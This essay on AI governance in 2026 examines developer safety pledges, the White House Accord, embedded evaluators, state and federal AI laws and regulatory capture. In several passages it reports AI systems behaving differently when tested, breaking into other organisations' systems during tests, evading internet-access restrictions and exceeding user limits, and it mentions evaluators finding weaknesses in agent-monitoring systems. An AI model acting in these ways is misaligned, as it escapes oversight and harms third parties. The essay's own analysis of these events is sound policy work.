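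*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from American courts' oversight of sentencing software to the EU's AI Act. Rost judged that the developers' voluntary commitments had the weakest institutional design, but one person made all the ratings, and Rost presents the patterns in them as hypotheses. More worryingly, Rost notes that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and behave differently. A developer could therefore follow its framework, publish every result and still be wrong about how its model behaves outside tests.

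### When the promises became expensive

In April 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

There is a reasonable case for such a clause, because OpenAI protects few people by withholding a weapon recipe that a rival's model already gives to anyone who asks. But the clause also lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. A second unsafe model can also add to the danger, for instance by reaching people the first one didn't.

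Anthropic had by then begun to revise its own promises. In its first framework, from September 2023, it defined a scale of AI Safety Levels and committed to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections, because the model might help novices build biological weapons. *Obsolete*'s "Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments" pointed out that level 4 still lacked the detailed definition Anthropic had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that it had changed the system in October 2024, and that it had since published capability thresholds for level 4. *Obsolete* answered that the original promise also covered tests for early warning signs.

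This lapse probably did little harm, because Anthropic had concluded that the model didn't need level 4 protections. But it shows how easily a company can get out of a promise by rewriting the document before the promise is due.

The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would be futile and that if careful developers dropped out, the least careful ones would set the pace. It instead promised regular public reports on the risks from its models and set out what it thought the whole industry should do.

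Anthropic, itself a developer, is describing the collective action problem from the first section. It may well be right that one company pausing alone would achieve little. But a pledge to pause only with a big lead applies only when the company would risk little by pausing, and no company needs a pledge to pause then. The public reports are an improvement, since outsiders can check whether they appear and criticise their contents. METR reviewed the section on automated AI research in both the February and the August 2026 reports.

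Some defenders of the policy saw the frameworks as a way to test safety practices that a legislature could later make compulsory, and never thought the promises needed to be unbreakable. That is a sensible use, but people had good reason to read the 2023 version as a guarantee.

### The summer of 2026 and the White House Accord

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures, some of which reflect better on the companies than others. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs. But Hugging Face had detected the intrusion into its systems a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, and Google disclosed its three May break-ins in September,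 after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the chief executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and with OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. It fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text, in which each company promises to:

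- monitor its models during training and use, especially for help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical threats
- give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks it too
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of the whole system

The clearest promise is that models will "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A victim can recognise a breach, at least afterwards. Most of the rest depends on words such as "robust" and "independent", which the signatories did not define. They agreed to meet to set standards, so the companies will have a large say in defining them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they also named no common auditor or testing method. The auditors report to the company's own board committee, and none of the four promises obliges a company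 to stop anything. In that respect the Accord is weaker than the commitments some of the same companies made in Seoul.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories took on no new legal duties. A company that breaks a public promise still runs some legal risk, because the FTC can treat the breach as deception, as it did with Facebook. But a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company's controls weren't "robust".

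The government had already shown a preference for informal arrangements. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies in August to clear up confusion over its rules for frontier models, then kept the rules private. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company has broken them. Trump described the Accord's approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

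### Do the pauses show that companies can restrain themselves?

OpenAI has since done some of what Altman said it would do. In August 2026 it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it paused training again, after an agent got around the restrictions on its internet access. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that didn't reliably stay within its users' limits in internal tests. These decisions cost OpenAI money, since the release planned for October was worth a great deal.

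Anthropic followed on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it would delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

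Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to proceed. Anthropic had already disclosed in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, that it was delaying the training of a new model by more than a month. A company can face lawsuits over a false prospectus, so the disclosure makes the delay more credible. But the announcement is less impressive, because Anthropic presented a decision it had made weeks earlier as a new step.

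The delay didn't hurt Anthropic's share price either. The shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, closed almost 16% higher on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but they clearly didn't see it as a serious loss.

Anthropic also promised to wait until 14 days after training any new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Much AI research could count as either safety or capabilities research, and Anthropic decides how to classify it.

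A pause after a scandal is weak evidence that a company is reliable, because an unreliable company would also have good reasons to pause. Suppose an observer thinks a company is as likely to be reliable as not. After a public incident, 90% of reliable companies might pause, but so might 70% of unreliable ones, which fear lawsuits and new laws. A pause should then raise the observer's estimate that the company is reliable from 50% to only 56% (0.9 ÷ 1.6). If nobody is watching, perhaps 30% of reliable companies and 3% of unreliable ones would pause, and a pause would raise the estimate to 91% (0.3 ÷ 0.33). The percentages are made up, but OpenAI's pauses clearly belong to the first case, because they came after its agents had broken into another company.

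Anthropic's delay is somewhere in between. No single incident prompted it, but Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models in July and had just sold shares to the public. Amodei's account of an earlier delay is better evidence. He has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, before the summer's disclosures, and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. If he is right, Anthropic began holding back a valuable model in the same month that it dropped its formal pledge to pause. Its written policy was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour, although this time the difference favoured the public. Outsiders still have little basis for predicting what Anthropic will do next, except its managers' judgement.

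### Embedded evaluators

Both companies have also agreed to admit embedded evaluators, who have access like an employee's. They can observe a model during training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its promises. Earlier evaluators mostly tested a model shortly before release, and those tests would have missed the 2026 break-ins.

Amodei made his pledge on 12 September and Altman quickly matched it, but the details have been harder to settle. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no agreed way to fund them.

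#### Who pays

Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, although Anthropic would prefer pooled or government money in the long run, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The two have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. With that much to lose, Accenture is in a similar position to PwC, which Facebook chose and paid.

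On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published a letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with conditions that the deal seems not to meet. The letter calls for evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess and to take no payment that depends on their findings.

METR comes closer to meeting those conditions. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it free access to their models. It can afford to refuse fees because donors pledged about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That is a lot for a non-profit, but Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest an average of at least $200 million a year.

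Donors can have interests too. David Sacks, the investor and former White House adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a more detailed version of this complaint. It traces how people move between AI companies, evaluators and the charities that fund those evaluators, and argues that most of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members belong to the same small network. A second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), argues that the forum's conflict-of-interest rules miss recent employment at the company under review, past consulting and pending job offers, and that they let donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

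Bak-Coleman shows that these evaluators have motives to be lenient, but not that they have been lenient. Most people who understand frontier models well enough to inspect them have worked for or alongside the developers, just as INPO's nuclear inspectors came from the utilities. But the loopholes on job offers and donors' shareholdings look easy to close, and the forum has no good excuse for leaving them open.

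#### Who chooses

Developers choose their evaluators, which may matter more than whether they pay them. Even an unpaid evaluator wants to be invited back, and a harsh report could put that at risk. Bak-Coleman notes that the forum's rules can't remove this pressure. A public body that assigned evaluators to companies could remove it, but none exists.

The evidence so far is still fairly encouraging. In the autumn, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Anthropic had invited METR to examine its internal data, and the finding is awkward for a company whose chief executive wants the industry to slow down.

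#### Who may publish

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares three of the arrangements.

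| Evaluator | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Needs no approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
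| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports. OpenAI can ask to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that selected access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI described the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. It appears to be judging itself by the easier of the two promises, although it also called this a first phase.

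Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reprint of a CNBC report. The dismissals may discourage employees from talking even if OpenAI is right. One of the two says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. At Boeing, too, the people who knew about the worst simulator result were employees, and they apparently never told the regulator.

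#### How much six people can do

A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. But in March 2026 a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October two people did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. If one or two people can find several weaknesses in three weeks, there are probably many more.

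In the deterrence condition, embedded evaluators raise the chance of detection but not the penalty. They can publish a damning report, but they can't stop a training run or block a release. INPO's inspectors were in the same position at Peach Bottom, where the utility changed its management only after the federal regulator shut down the plant.

### The race to the top

Amodei has a broader answer to the sceptics, which he calls the "race to the top". It is also his justification for building frontier AI while warning that it is dangerous. In outline, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues as follows:

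1. The danger from AI is not fixed. It depends heavily on how developers build it and how societies govern it.
2. A careful company that is among the leaders can show that safer methods work, and can publish them.
3. Talented recruits, customers and journalists favour the careful company, so its rivals copy what it does.
4. The whole industry therefore becomes safer than it would be if the careful company didn't exist.

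His evidence for the third step comes from hiring. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few people have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Competitors have also imitated Anthropic publicly. They followed when it published the first safety framework in 2023, and Altman matched its pledge on embedded evaluators.

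The two-developer example from the first section shows when this can work. There, a developer earned 1 point more by being hasty than by being careful, whatever the other developer did. Suppose that recruits and customers now move 1.5 points from a hasty developer to a careful one. Against a careful rival, a developer then earns 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 points by being hasty and 3 by being careful. Against a hasty rival, it earns 1 point by being hasty and 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 by being careful. Because being careful earns more in both cases, no regulator is needed.

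But recruits and customers can reward only what they can see, such as a framework or a press release about evaluators. They can't see how well a company guards its weights or how much its evaluators miss. The 2023 commitments show the same pattern. Every company published its models' capabilities, but 11 of 16 published nothing adequate on weight security. The reward also has to exceed what a developer gains from rushing, and that gain grows as the race gets closer. If the gain rose from 1 point to 2, it would exceed the 1.5 points from recruits and customers.

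SaferAI's grades suggest that companies don't copy one another's good practices very thoroughly. SaferAI calculated that a company could score 52% by adopting the good practices already found across the twelve frameworks, but the highest actual score was 35%. Companies can also copy changes that weaken their commitments. OpenAI made its requirements depend on its rivals' conduct in 2025, and Anthropic did much the same in 2026.

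Other critics think the race itself is harmful. Amodei admits that being ahead makes it easier to influence rivals but also speeds up the whole field. thezvi replies that Anthropic is running two races, one towards safety and one towards superintelligence, and draws its competitors into both. Speeding up the field to gain influence is a bad trade if even the most careful company falls far short of what is safe. Amodei also says the strategy still works to some extent from second place, so Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep much of its influence.

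The strength of this objection depends on what would have happened without Anthropic, which nobody can test. OpenAI and Google would certainly have built frontier models anyway. They might have built them more slowly without a strong competitor, and perhaps with less attention to safety.

A related objection is that a company full of worried experts makes building advanced AI look respectable. The commentator Liron Shapira has called this "tractability washing", meaning that if people who take the danger seriously are still building AI, everybody else will assume the danger is manageable. Sacks makes nearly the opposite accusation, that the worry is a commercial tactic. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reports both views and concludes that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say. They probably do, and Anthropic's decision to hold back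 Mythos is consistent with that. But a sincere company under enough pressure can still persuade itself to break a promise, as Hobbhahn warned fourteen months before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

Amodei defends the race to the top, but in the same essay he asks for binding federal rules and writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

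## The United States government as regulator of AI

Amodei addresses his appeal for binding rules to the US government, which has more power over frontier AI than any other government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all headquartered in the United States. But since January 2025 the federal government has cancelled its own rules and attacked the states' rules. By December 2026 Congress had not passed a safety law for frontier models.

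### Reversals in Washington

President Biden made the first federal attempt at binding rules in an executive order of October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Developers had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), including how they protected its weights and what their safety tests had found. The order gave nobody the power to block a release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it hadn't finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

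The Republican platform had said Trump would do this. A president can issue an executive order without Congress, and the next president can cancel it just as easily, so a developer that dislikes an order can do the minimum it requires and wait for an election.

Republicans in Congress then tried to stop the states from regulating AI themselves. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Amodei wrote in *The New York Times* that without a federal plan the ban would bring "the worst of both worlds", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. Attorneys general from both parties also objected. In July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, and a second attempt to pass one in the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer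 Protections for Three Years* (2026).

In December 2025 Trump tried again, this time without Congress, by signing an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one worked mainly as a threat. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue in return, and by June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

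The administration has offered little to replace the rules it opposes. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI, but none of these aims concerns a catastrophe (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Order 14409 includes some measures against national security risks but rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

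In September 2026 Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (AP, 2026). Later that month he signed the White House Accord, which leaves room for future regulation. This was a change of tone, and he may have felt he had to act after the summer's break-ins. But he has opposed compulsory safety rules throughout, and the Accord contains none.

### What the states require

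California came close to a much stricter law in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. For a first violation that caused harm, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, or $10 million for the cheapest model covered.

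Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. They dropped a plan for a new state agency and, at Anthropic's suggestion, narrowed the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had happened. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it anyway. He argued that a model's size and cost don't reliably show how dangerous it is, because a small model in a sensitive setting can do more damage than a large one that answers customers' questions. That is true of many harms, but the largest models are also the most likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen before. A state that can inspect only a few models therefore has good reason to start with the largest.

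Salvaggio (2026) points out in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* that OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and lobbied Newsom for the veto, although Altman had asked Congress for similar safeguards. Salvaggio allows a kinder reading, that OpenAI objected to a state making the rules rather than to the rules themselves.

A year later Newsom signed Wiener's replacement, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. An earlier version required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that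 requirement before the final vote.

New York also weakened its RAISE Act before it became law. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December. The changes removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and made most of the text follow California's law. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. The law takes effect in January 2027.

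Illinois has brought back one of the missing pieces. Its SB 315 requires yearly audits from 2028.

The provisions that survived in California and New York mostly require disclosure. Neither state can block the release of a model simply because it is dangerous. Disclosure is still worth having, because companies could once ignore their own safety frameworks without legal consequences, and in California a company that breaks its framework now breaks the law. It can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

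The fines are small. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the main duties cover, takes in that much in about 18 hours. Under the deterrence condition, such a fine prevents only violations worth less than $1 million to the company, even if detection is certain. Keeping quiet about a serious incident just before a major release could easily be worth more. Bad publicity and lawsuits would hurt the company further, but only if somebody found out about the violation, and until the Illinois audits begin, that depends heavily on employees speaking up.

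Critics of state AI laws usually object that companies would have to follow fifty different ones. Erin Houchin, a Republican congresswoman, warned that such a patchwork would make the country fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The patchwork could become a serious problem for AI law as a whole, since states have passed rules on subjects ranging from hiring software to chatbots for children. But the objection is a weak argument against the frontier safety laws, because there are only three and New York rewrote its own to resemble California's.

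### Evidence of capture

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials towards the problems and solutions they prefer. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned the industry's influence over academic research, and nine mentioned its control over the information officials receive. The experts mostly feared that regulatory capture would lead to no rules, weak rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others.

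Interviews with 17 people can show how capture might work but not how often it happens. The ranking is still useful because the form of influence they named most often leaves little trace. A company that persuades officials to think of AI safety as a contest with China may never need to lobby against a particular clause.

AI companies try to influence regulation through lobbying and election spending. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Meta spent about $24 million. Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges, including money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February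 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

Spending on this scale gives legislators a reason to be careful, but it doesn't always get the companies what they want. The Senate's 99–1 vote went against much of the industry. Legislators seem to resist the companies more readily when they only have to reject an unpopular proposal than when they have to write and pass a law.

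The licensing of AI chips for China is more troubling because a company got what it wanted from the officials who were supposed to control it. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to make it harder for China to use them for military purposes or to catch up in frontier AI. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Trump said the government would take 25% of the proceeds, which gave it a financial interest in approving sales.

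By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. Tencent could buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000, although the Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies. No chips had left for China by that date, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping the H200 there.

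The case of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, raises similar doubts about enforcement. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating whether it had smuggled restricted chips. Then Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said his department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions.

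None of this proves that anyone traded a favour. Supporters of the sales had a respectable argument that China would build its own chip industry faster if it were cut off from American chips. But the administration also argues that safety rules would let China catch up. If China's progress were its main worry, it would be unlikely to approve hundreds of thousands of advanced chips for Chinese companies while refusing to make American developers test their models. Both decisions suit the companies that sell chips and models.

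### Do safety rules protect the largest developers?

In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, in turn accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, claiming that it uses fear of AI to win rules that suit it. He also blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

People with very different politics share part of his worry. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns of a "safety cartel" in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American developers want to slow the frontier just when they are being undercut by Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A Mozilla report in September put the best of these about four months behind the leading closed American models. Von Thun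 and Loke both think the companies' fears about safety are largely sincere.

Amodei replied to Sacks that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties, so it puts most of the burden on Anthropic and its largest rivals. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute how well such exemptions protect them. They might be right, because a large customer may demand the same audits from every supplier, including exempt ones. But a start-up that only builds a product on another company's model would have very few duties.

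The companies' behaviour also fits poorly with the charge that strict rules protect the largest developers. If they did, those developers should have welcomed SB 1047, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. They have consistently wanted one national standard in place of state laws, which would benefit start-ups too.

Sacks's argument is stronger for rules about who may compete. Requiring every developer to test its models for help with bioweapons costs the large developers money, whereas banning Chinese open-weight models in the name of safety would bring them customers. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about those models. The warnings may well be correct, since users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. A legislator could distinguish concern for safety from commercial interest by asking whether a proposed rule would also require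 the company proposing it to change anything.

### Fast when it wants to be

The federal government has moved quickly on other AI questions, so slowness doesn't fully explain the lack of federal rules. In June 2026 it caused foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models to be suspended. Congress had passed no new law to regulate frontier models, so the executive branch evidently had other ways to restrict one when it chose.

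Restricting access by nationality makes sense if the main danger is that a foreign power will get hold of an American capability. It does much less about other dangers, because Americans can misuse a model too, and a model can escape from its test environment regardless of who has an account. The suspension therefore served national advantage more than general safety, although denying hostile governments a model that is good at hacking does protect people. Even as a way to hold China back, it was hard to reconcile with the chip approvals of the previous months, which would have helped Chinese companies train their own models.

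On November 7th *The New York Times* published an investigation of the chip licences. On the 16th the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in foreign data centres, and on the 23rd it put Megaspeed on its export blacklist. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the same month, in a scandal over his personal ties to a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the board to take him back while Nvidia's exports were still under investigation, and it reinstated him after 11 days.

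The budget for testing models shows how low a priority safety has been. Biden's administration created an AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department. Trump's administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. AP reports that it gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. Britain has about a fifth of America's population and no developer the size of OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic expects to invest an average of $200 million a year in its arrangement with Accenture, about 20 times the American centre's budget.

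Even when the law requires a test before release, an underfunded agency may not finish it in time. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reviews a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI had enough staff to finish only four in every ten evaluations on time, developers could legally release the other six models without a completed test.

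More money would help the centre, and the amount needed is small. A draft bill from June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year for it, ten times its current budget. According to the institute's review, government staff could do the assessments themselves because there are only about five frontier developers, and they might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

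### The FRONTIER Act

That draft, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman and computer engineer, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It combined audits of the largest developers with a three-year ban on state laws about how companies build AI models. Two large technology trade groups supported it. Unions and consumer groups rejected the ban, and the Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

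The draft would have had to pass through up to eight House committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it into separate bills. Eleven of them cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte told a broadband industry conference (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced on 23 July. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out how it would work:

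- Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks, and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
- Developers with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and undergo a yearly outside audit.
- Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending must also hire an independent verification organisation, which the government licenses, to assess their safety continuously.
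- If that organisation decides that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

This law is in some ways much stronger than California's. Fines for breaking the ordinary rules can reach $1 million per violation per day. A developer with $5 billion in revenue that ignored one rule for a year could owe $365 million, about 7% of that revenue. Violating an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation would be a crime. State attorneys general could enforce the ordinary rules alongside the federal government, so a lenient administration could not let every violation go unpunished.

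The standard for safety is much weaker. The assessors would judge whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a model with expected benefits of $500 billion would pass if it had a less than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that cost $5 trillion. No aviation regulator would accept those odds, however useful the aircraft. The calculation also doesn't account for who gains and who loses. The developer and its customers would get most of the benefits, but a catastrophe such as an epidemic could harm people who never used the model.

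An official who has to declare a catastrophe "imminent" before stopping a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars will also be tempted to wait for better evidence. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash, despite its own estimate that more would follow. The FRONTIER Act gives the decision to restrict a model to the commerce secretary, whose department also approved the chip sales. Federal officials would have no other way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

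The developers would also hire their own assessors, as Facebook hired PwC. Licensing could keep out the worst assessors, and the bill calls for yearly government reports on whether assessors are independent. In June, Anthropic proposed a better solution, a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies so that developers can't choose a lenient one. The proposal, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, would also have required at least one evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. Anthropic later chose Accenture as its own evaluator and pays it, so Accenture presumably would not meet that requirement.

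OpenAI backs the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). OpenAI's support fits Salvaggio's kinder reading, since the bill includes audits and incident reports like those in SB 1047 and would apply them nationally. It also fits the harsher one, because the bill would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. According to the summary, the bill targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

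Trahan has since started rewriting the bill. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal law, Lau and colleagues report, citing *Politico*. It would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. That would improve the bill but probably make it less likely to become law, because the midterms gave Democrats both houses of Congress but not the presidency.

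Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House. The 99–1 vote shows that majorities this large are possible on AI. But that vote left the states free to act and required nothing of the federal government, so it was much easier to agree on than new duties for the country's most valuable companies would be.

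### Proposals to slow or stop

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published five principles for a federal law. Common Dreams (2026) summarises them as compulsory risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally; independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models; embedded evaluators; a waiting period before a model can help build its successors; and safety thresholds that developers must meet before going further. Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend, according to the Greek news report *Anthropic* (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026).

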